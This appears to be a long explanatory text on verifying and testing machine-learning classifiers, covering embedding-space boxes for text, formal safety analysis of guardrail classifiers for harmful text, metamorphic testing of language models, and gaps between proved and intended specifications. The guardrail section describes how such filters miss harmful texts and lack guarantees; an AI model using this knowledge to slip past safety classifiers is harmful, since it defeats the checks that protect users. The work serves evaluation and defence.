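| One box for the whole class, shrunk to exclude the other | 0.0 / 0.0 | not given | 50.9 / 37.1 |

ERAN verified almost all of the smallest balls around medical questions, but these balls contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. The boxes around edited sentences did better than the larger balls on both measures. For R-U-A-Robot, the boxes and the larger balls have almost the same volume, so the improvement comes from the boxes' shape.

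In the *ANTONIO* experiments, training against the worst points in the boxes further raised the share of R-U-A-Robot boxes that Marabou could verify, from 11.7% to 45.1%.

The 47.7% of new variants that fall inside boxes include some in boxes that no verifier has proved. If 45.1% of the boxes are proved and contain an average number of variants, only about 22% of the new variants have a guarantee. The true share may be lower, because smaller boxes are easier to prove and contain fewer variants. The new variants also come partly from the same editing rules as the boxes, so questions that people write themselves may fall outside the boxes more often.

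A box can also contain a sentence from the wrong class. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't about whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies it.

The same procedure produced safeNLP, a benchmark in the verification competitions of 2025 and 2026. Ladner and colleagues write that the field still has no generally accepted benchmarks for text. They suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger language systems.

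### Proving properties of a guardrail classifier

Guardrail classifiers are filters of this kind that flag harmful text going into or coming out of a language model. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues described what they call the first formal safety analysis of such classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026). They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

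Each classifier turns a text into a vector x, the model's last hidden state. A final step, called the head, computes

score(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of the products w_i·x_i, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the text if its score exceeds a threshold τ.

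Kezins and colleagues defined "harmful" by running 10,000 examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, through each classifier and drawing rotated boxes around the resulting hidden states, as in *ANTONIO*. The property holds if every point in each box scores above the threshold τ.

No search is necessary to check this. The sigmoid always increases, so the lowest score occurs where z = w·x + b is lowest. Each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. If w_i is positive or zero, the worst value of x_i is its lower limit l_i. If w_i is negative, it is the upper limit u_i. Therefore

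z_min = min(w_1·l_1, w_1·u_1) + ... + min(w_d·l_d, w_d·u_d) + b,

where d is the number of coordinates. The property holds exactly when σ(z_min) > τ. Each coordinate appears only once in z, so this bound is exact, unlike the interval bounds for the loan network.

For example, suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, w = (2, −1), b = 0.5 and τ = 0.5. The classifier then flags a text when z = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5 is above 0. Three known harmful texts have hidden states (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Their values of z are 0.5, 3.5 and 3.5, so their scores are 0.62, 0.97 and 0.97, and the classifier flags all three.

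Without rotation, the box runs from 1 to 3 in both coordinates. The score is lowest at (1, 3), where x1 is smallest and x2 is largest. There z = 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the score is 0.38, so the property is false, although none of the three texts is at that point.

The three points vary most along one diagonal and least along the other, so the rotated box limits the sum and the difference of the coordinates. The sum x1 + x2 lies between 3 and 6, and the difference x1 − x2 between −1 and 1. In these terms,

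z = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5.

The lowest value is 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62, so the rotated box passes. But if a fourth harmful text were at (1, 3), no box containing all four could pass.

### Replacing the box with a probability

A box treats a remote corner like any other point. Kezins and colleagues therefore also modelled the harmful hidden states as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. Component c has a weight π_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how the coordinates vary together. The value of z for this component is then normally distributed with

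mean m_c = w·μ_c + b and variance s_c² = wᵀ·Σ_c·w.

The probability that a random point from the mixture scores above the threshold, called its coverage, is

sum over all components c of π_c · [1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m_c) / s_c)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

A single Gaussian fitted to the three harmful texts in the example gives z a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2. The coverage is then 96%, although the classifier flags all three texts. If we ignore the correlation between the coordinates, the variance rises to 3.33 and the coverage falls to 91%. Kezins and colleagues had to ignore correlations for Llama because its hidden state has too many coordinates for a full covariance matrix.

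### How the three guardrails did

For all three classifiers, every box configuration had a counterexample, whether it used one box or several. Kezins and colleagues tried two thresholds. The first best balances missed harmful texts against false alarms, and the second is low enough to flag all 100 harmful texts in a test set. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test texts flagged | Harmless test texts flagged | Mixture coverage |
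|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |

Lowering BERT's threshold raises its coverage from 55% to 100%, but the classifier then flags 59 of 100 harmless texts. A filter that blocked everything would also have 100% coverage, so coverage is of little use without the false-alarm rate.

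The coverage figures are also hard to reconcile with the test results. Both the coverage and the share of harmful test texts flagged estimate how often a classifier flags ToxiGen's harmful texts, so they should roughly agree. Llama flagged all 100, which would be extremely unlikely if it missed one harmful text in five. BERT flagged 86, far more than expected from its coverage of 55%. The test texts may be unusual, but more likely the mixtures fit the hidden states poorly. BERT's low coverage is therefore weak evidence that it is less safe than GPT-2.

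### What a counterexample in the box means

Kezins and colleagues can't turn a counterexample back into text, and there may be no text that produces it. To show that the failures are real, they looked at the harmful texts they had built the boxes from. Some of these scored as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2.

This shows that the classifiers miss harmful texts. But a single box contains every example used to build it, so one missed example makes the property false. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 examples would have shown this without any verification. With several boxes, the result is less clear, because the clustering method can leave unusual examples outside every box. A counterexample might then lie in an empty corner of a box.

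A proof would also have covered only the head. It would guarantee that the classifier flags any text whose hidden state lies in the box, but whether a reworded harmful text has such a hidden state depends on the rest of the language model, which the proof would not cover.

A box may exclude most harmful texts. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama from 9,900 examples, it contained only 23% of the held-out harmful examples, compared with 83% for GPT-2. They conclude that Llama's representations of harm are widely scattered. However, the number of coordinates explains part of the difference. A new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900 on any one coordinate. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent, a new example would be inside all the ranges only 44% of the time. For the smallest GPT-2, which has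 768 coordinates, the figure is 86%.

The region also depends on the kinds of harm in the examples. Boxes built from hate speech provide no guarantee about requests for weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Adding examples of these other harms would make the region larger and the property harder to prove.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that current guardrails lack deterministic safety guarantees. That is probably true, but they tested only three classifiers, which they trained themselves, and no commercial products.

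### Metamorphic relations between sentences

Metamorphic relations do not use regions of the embedding space. Testing them requires only the model's outputs, so it works for models of any size, including those whose weights are not public.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 and tested them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate sentiment, and name the relation between two things in a text. Of about 560,000 tests, 18% violated a metamorphic relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2.

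The rate varied much more between relations:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the answer | Tests violated |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same answer | 10% |
| Changing capital letters | Same answer | 10% |
| Adding an unrelated sentence | Same answer | 11% |
| Paraphrasing | Same answer | 17% |
| Misspelling a word | Same answer | 20% |
| Adding a negation | Different answer | 27% |
| Swapping two things whose relation is one-way | Opposite relation | 80% |

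The first row, in which the input is unchanged, is a useful baseline. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same input. Zheng and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the model always picks the most probable word, because of differences in software and hardware. Changing capital letters led to about as many violations as changing nothing, although this comparison is approximate because the mix of tasks differs between relations.

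The researchers also had the correct answers to the original inputs. In about 11% of the tests, the relation failed even though the model answered the original input correctly, so the test may have found an error that checking that answer alone would miss. In about 27%, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong, often because the model made a similar mistake twice.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example from a newer model, GPT-4o. The model was given a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", since it was supposed to use only the passage. After the tool added some spaces, the model answered "cirque". GPT-4o is now old too, and the rates for the other three models are weak evidence about current models.

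### Where the false alarms come from

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. They chose up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so rare violations count as much as common ones. Multiplying 18% by 62% therefore doesn't give the share of all tests that found a real fault.

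The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. One misspelling turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul", which a person might not understand either. Some other changes left the meaning intact when the relation required a different answer.

Comparing the answers caused other errors. Cho and colleagues used another language model to score how similar two free-form answers were in meaning, and counted them as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. Two answers that both meant "unknown" sometimes did not count as the same. Two different answers can also both be correct, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, notes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the test oracle, so errors in the score become errors in the test.

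A relation can also suit one task but not another. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a label of "positive", but it may reasonably raise a numerical sentiment score.

The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Earlier studies of language software reported rates of up to 57%, so Cho and colleagues see no sign that large language models make the problem much worse.

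Repeating the tests doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues ran each of 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed all ten times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. Each rerun uses the same bad input, so keeping only the most consistent failures would favour these false alarms over real faults.

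Terragni recommends rerunning the same tests whenever the model or its instructions change and checking whether the failure rate changes. False alarms don't matter much for this comparison if their share stays the same. But a new model whose answers are worded more freely could get lower similarity scores and appear to fail more often without making more mistakes.

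## When does a proved property differ from the intended one?

A verifier can prove a formula that doesn't match what people want from the classifier. This specification gap can remain even when the query uses the right units and the proof accounts for rounding. The formula may be so strict that a classifier has to give wrong answers to satisfy it, or so weak that a useless classifier satisfies it.

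### Balls that contain another class

Local robustness requires the same class throughout a ball, which is appropriate only if every input in the ball belongs to that class. Suppose the bank's loan officers would reject anyone with an income of at most 0.6 unless their savings exceed 0.5. The small network accepts everyone within L-infinity distance 0.25 of the applicant at (0.8, 0.2), so a verifier can prove robustness for that radius. But the ball contains the applicant at (0.55, 0.2), whom the officers would reject, so the proof guarantees that the network misclassifies this applicant.

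Researchers call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. If the classifier is right about x, it is an input x* for which

|x* − x| ≤ ε, class(x*) = class(x), and the true class of x* differs from that of x.

An ordinary adversarial example is the reverse, because the classifier's answer changes although the true class doesn't.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) looked for such inputs among MNIST's handwritten digits. Their program takes an image, such as an 8, and searches for a similar image of another digit, which it may rotate, shift or resize. It then changes the 8 to resemble that image as closely as the radius allows. For the 2020 study, one researcher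 also altered 50 images by hand.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

| L-infinity radius | Altered by | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 21% may be too high. The 2019 paper has the same figure in a table, but according to its text, 14 of 100 images met the 70% threshold. The higher figure may count every image whose most common answer changed.

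Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, the network gave the original digit 96% of the time, which is consistent with the certificate. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of these images, and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it didn't guarantee that the network would be right on 87% of images under attack.

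The certificate for an image guarantees that the network gives its original answer throughout the ball. The network must therefore be wrong wherever in the ball people see a different digit, and we can know this without running it.

### How a network can ignore a visible change

MNIST images are almost entirely black and white. At radius 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which is enough to draw a faint new stroke and fade an old one. At radius 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier can correctly label two digits of different classes and be robust around both.

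Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that is robust for the wrong reason. It rounds every pixel to black or white before passing the image to a network, so changing a pure black or white pixel by less than 0.5 has no effect. If someone turns a 1 into a 4 with strokes of brightness 0.49, people see a 4, but the rounded image is still a 1.

Such a classifier can do well on the test set because MNIST contains few faint strokes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the dataset also has misleading patterns that persist under large changes to an image. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, though it would presumably help little with handwriting in general.

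They also found that training for larger radii made networks agree with people less often on the altered images. At radius 0.3, an undefended network gave the new digit for 33% of the successful images, while two networks designed to resist L-infinity changes never did. But there were only about 21 such images, and in the 2019 study the undefended network got none of its L-infinity images right either. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits improved agreement, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

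### The same problem in photographs

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found images of the wrong class within a much smaller radius, 8/255, on CIFAR-10's small photographs. Under attack, its best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one of the humans did with high confidence.

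By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In about 280 of them, the network and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. A classifier that always agreed with people would therefore fail the usual robustness test on some of these images.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. However, the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures, so the new score favours this network over others. They assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 altered images. If some of those look like a different class to people, the network's "correct" answers on them are invariance errors.

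Proofs often use radii so small that a perturbation is unlikely to change the correct label. For example, Le and Cao used a radius of 0.008 on MNIST, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps, so people would probably still see the same digit.

The same problem arises when a property covers changes in meaning. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies how far an image can change in a described direction, such as colour or style, before the model's answer changes. In one example, making a samosa rounder changes the answer to "gyoza", a kind of dumpling. If the altered picture looks like a gyoza, the new answer is right, and a rule that forbids it is wrong. No standard measure can determine whether it does, so the researchers inspected examples by eye.

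*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) studies classifiers that first identify concepts, such as an object's colour, and then use them to choose a class. It alters images with a generative model and measures how the concepts change. These measures include real changes made by the generator, so a high value doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake.

There is also evidence that training for small radii can make a network's invariances more sensible. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ a lot but activate a chosen neuron similarly. On average, the images generated for networks trained to resist changes of 4/255 were easier to recognise than those generated for an ordinary network. But the test measured recognition by other networks, and it didn't examine whether the true class changes inside a ball.

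### Harmless changes outside the ball

A smaller radius makes it less likely that the ball contains inputs from another class, but it also leaves more harmless changes unconstrained. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested an MNIST network that had withstood all known attacks at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright stroke. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network failed on every image.

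Another attack, which required no knowledge of the network, drew a straight line across each image in a random direction. It took a median of six tries to find an error.

A larger radius can't fix this. The background changes are so large that a ball containing them would also contain images of other digits.

In a photograph used as an example by Tramèr and colleagues, an L2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible. An L2 ball around the original photograph that is large enough to contain one of these changed images also contains the other, although the classifier should change its label for the pineapple and keep it for the noise.

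They also prove that a distance without this problem is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always place two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes, so one could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

This condition is very strict, and even the loan officers' simple rule doesn't meet it under ordinary distances. Among applicants without savings, someone with an income of 0.61 is much closer to a rejected applicant at 0.59 than to an accepted one at 1. A useful specification can still combine several perturbation sets, such as a small ball for sensor noise and a range of angles for rotation. Its limits can also come from experiments on what people tolerate.

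Dreossi and colleagues' definition of robustness lets an engineer exclude unrealistic inputs from a ball without changing its radius. Excluding all inputs whose true class has changed is harder, because it requires a formula for the class itself.

### Why invariance rules need companions

A constant classifier gives every input the same answer, so it satisfies every monotonicity rule and every rule of the form "if two inputs are related in this way, their classes are equal". Adding more such rules never excludes it. Jacobsen and colleagues use it as an extreme case because no change to the input can alter its answer, even a change that should.

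Invariance rules therefore need to be combined with rules that require the class to change. For the loan classifier, "reject anyone with no income" excludes a classifier that accepts everyone, and "accept anyone with an income of at least 0.8" excludes one that rejects everyone. Together they require the class to change somewhere between the two groups.

A companion property may not rule out trivial classifiers if it applies only when the classifier gives a particular answer on the original input. For example, a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies the rule that an accepted applicant must be rejected once their income and savings halve, because it never accepts anyone.

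A simple test shows whether a set of rules excludes constant classifiers. For each class, one assumes that the classifier always returns that class and checks whether at least one rule fails. With ten classes, this takes ten checks and doesn't require running a network. Certified accuracy needs no separate rule against constant classifiers, because it counts only correct answers. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a constant classifier scores 10% at every radius.

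High test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier reacts to every important change in its input. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that must tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with 500 coordinates. The classifier ignores ten of the coordinates when it computes the distance from the centre, yet it is right on nearly 100% of test points.

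The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1. If we enlarge only the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores until the total is 1.69, the point moves to the outer sphere, which has radius 1.3 (1.3² = 1.69), but the classifier's output is still "inner". This classifier would fail a companion rule that requires the output to change whenever a point moves from one sphere to the other.

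### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

Many researchers justify norm balls by citing the threat of an attacker who makes tiny changes to an input. Gilmer and colleagues found that this justification seldom fits real attacks. The well over fifty papers they criticised assume that the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly.

Real attackers usually have more freedom:

- People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes.
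- Spammers can design an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker's altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Training for robustness often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

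Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. He pointed out that security also depends on how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error, and that designers should weigh both kinds of error by how often they expect attacks. In one of the paper's examples, a robust network was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

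Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend robustness within norm balls as a minimal requirement, because a classifier that fails on tiny changes isn't safe against larger ones. They also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity of meaning in general. A second network could judge whether two images are similar, but an attacker might fool that network too. Methods for norm balls also help with other changes, such as rotations, where a verifier bounds the angle instead of pixel values. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks networks by their resistance to attacks, calls robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient".

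Robustness in a ball is necessary only if the true class is the same throughout the ball. Mangal and colleagues assume this in their main theorem, which states that a classifier's accuracy under any attack within the radius is at least its certified accuracy on unaltered inputs from the same distribution. The assumption, which they call mild, is reasonable for very small radii but false for MNIST at radius 0.4, where the network with a certified accuracy of 87% agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

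The other argument for norm balls is that they make progress measurable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a claim that a defence resists L2 changes of up to 1.5 can be disproved only by a successful attack within that limit. A successful attack that uses a larger change may show that the defence has little practical use, but the claim can still be true.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors originally intended norm balls as a toy problem, hoping that the solutions would also work elsewhere. By 2018 this didn't seem to have happened. Robustness had also proved hard to measure, since stronger attacks had shown that 18 defences were less robust than their designers had reported. Certification solves the measurement problem, because no later attack can overturn a correct proof.

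The norm ball remains standard in 2026. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the L2 ball as a common example for images, and Le and Cao use the L-infinity ball because related work does. They justify robustness partly by sensor noise and uncleaned data, which are better reasons for a small ball than the threat of an attacker.

### Checking a three-rule specification

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, list "specifiability" as one of seven main challenges for certifying systems that use machine learning. Some specification gaps are easy to find with simple checks. Suppose the bank writes three rules for its loan classifier, where an income or savings of 1 stands for $100,000:

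1. Anyone with an income of at least $80,000 gets a loan. The formula is: for all x, if x1 ≥ 80, then f(x) > 1.
2. Applicants similar to a good customer at (0.8, 0.2) get the same answer as that customer. The formula is: for all x, if |x − (0.8, 0.2)| ≤ 0.25, then class(x) = class(0.8, 0.2).
3. A lower income never turns a rejection into an acceptance. The formula is: for all a, b, if b1 ≤ a1 and b2 = a2, then (f(a) ≤ 1 implies f(b) ≤ 1).

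All inputs lie between 0 and 1. A verifier proves all three rules for the small network, which looks like a complete success.

A rule can be proved simply because no input meets its precondition. To check for this, we remove the condition on the output and ask the solver for any input that satisfies the remaining constraints. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the original rule holds only because it applies to nothing. This happens with rule 1, because its precondition gives income in thousands of dollars and no input can be as large as 80. With the precondition corrected to x1 ≥ 0.8, the rule still holds, since f is then at least 1.6.

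The same check finds confidence thresholds that no input reaches. For rule 3, the check should also include the condition that a is rejected, because the rule has no effect on a network that rejects nobody. The applicants at (0.4, 0) and (0.3, 0) are one pair that meets the full condition.

Mutation testing checks a program's tests by inserting faults into the program and seeing whether the tests detect them. We can check a specification in the same way by running the verifier on classifiers that are obviously wrong, each of which should fail at least one rule. The table uses the corrected rule 1.

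| Broken classifier | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everyone | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Rejects everyone | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Swaps "accept" and "reject" | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Swaps income and savings | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Treats everyone's savings as 0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Two broken classifiers satisfy the whole specification, one that accepts everyone and one that ignores savings. The bank could exclude the first by adding the rule "reject anyone with no income", and the second by adding a rule that accepts anyone with an income of at least 0.4 and savings of at least 0.9. The small network satisfies both new rules. Before we corrected rule 1, the classifier that rejects everyone would also have satisfied the specification.

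**Do people agree with the required answers?** To check this, we sample inputs from the region that a rule covers and ask people to label them without seeing the classifier's answers. In rule 2, the ball contains incomes from 0.55 to 1 and savings from 0 to 0.45. The loan officers would reject everyone in it with an income of up to 0.6, and these applicants make up one ninth of the ball. If the officers label 30 applicants drawn at random from the ball, the chance that the sample includes none of these applicants is about 3%.

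Random samples can miss smaller problem areas. In the digit experiment at radius 0.4, changes made by hand succeeded far more often than changes made by a program. The officers should therefore also look for the least suitable applicant in the ball. Inspecting text in the same way finds edits that change a sentence's meaning and cause false alarms.

The officers' labels show that the radius in rule 2 must be below 0.2. They also suggest a new rule, "reject anyone with an income of at most 0.6 and savings of at most 0.5". The small network violates it, for example at (0.55, 0.2), where f = 1.1. The three original proofs did not reveal this error, and rule 2 even required the network to treat this applicant like the good customer.

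**Does each formula match a requirement?** The last check compares the formulas with the bank's written lending policy, in both directions. Suppose rules 1 and 3 come directly from the policy. For rule 2, the closest requirement is that an error of up to $1,000 on the application form should not change the decision. This requirement covers all applicants and corresponds to a radius of 0.01, whereas rule 2 covers one good customer and uses a radius of 0.25.

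The bank can't extend rule 2 to everyone, because only a constant classifier would satisfy the extended rule. It has to decide how to handle applicants near the boundary, perhaps by having an employee check their forms.

Checking each policy requirement against the formulas can reveal requirements missing from the specification. For example, a bank's policy may count savings only if the applicant has held them for at least six months. If the network receives only the total amount, no formula about its current inputs can express this requirement. The bank has to either exclude recent deposits from the total before it runs the network, or add the age of the deposits as an input and train a new network.
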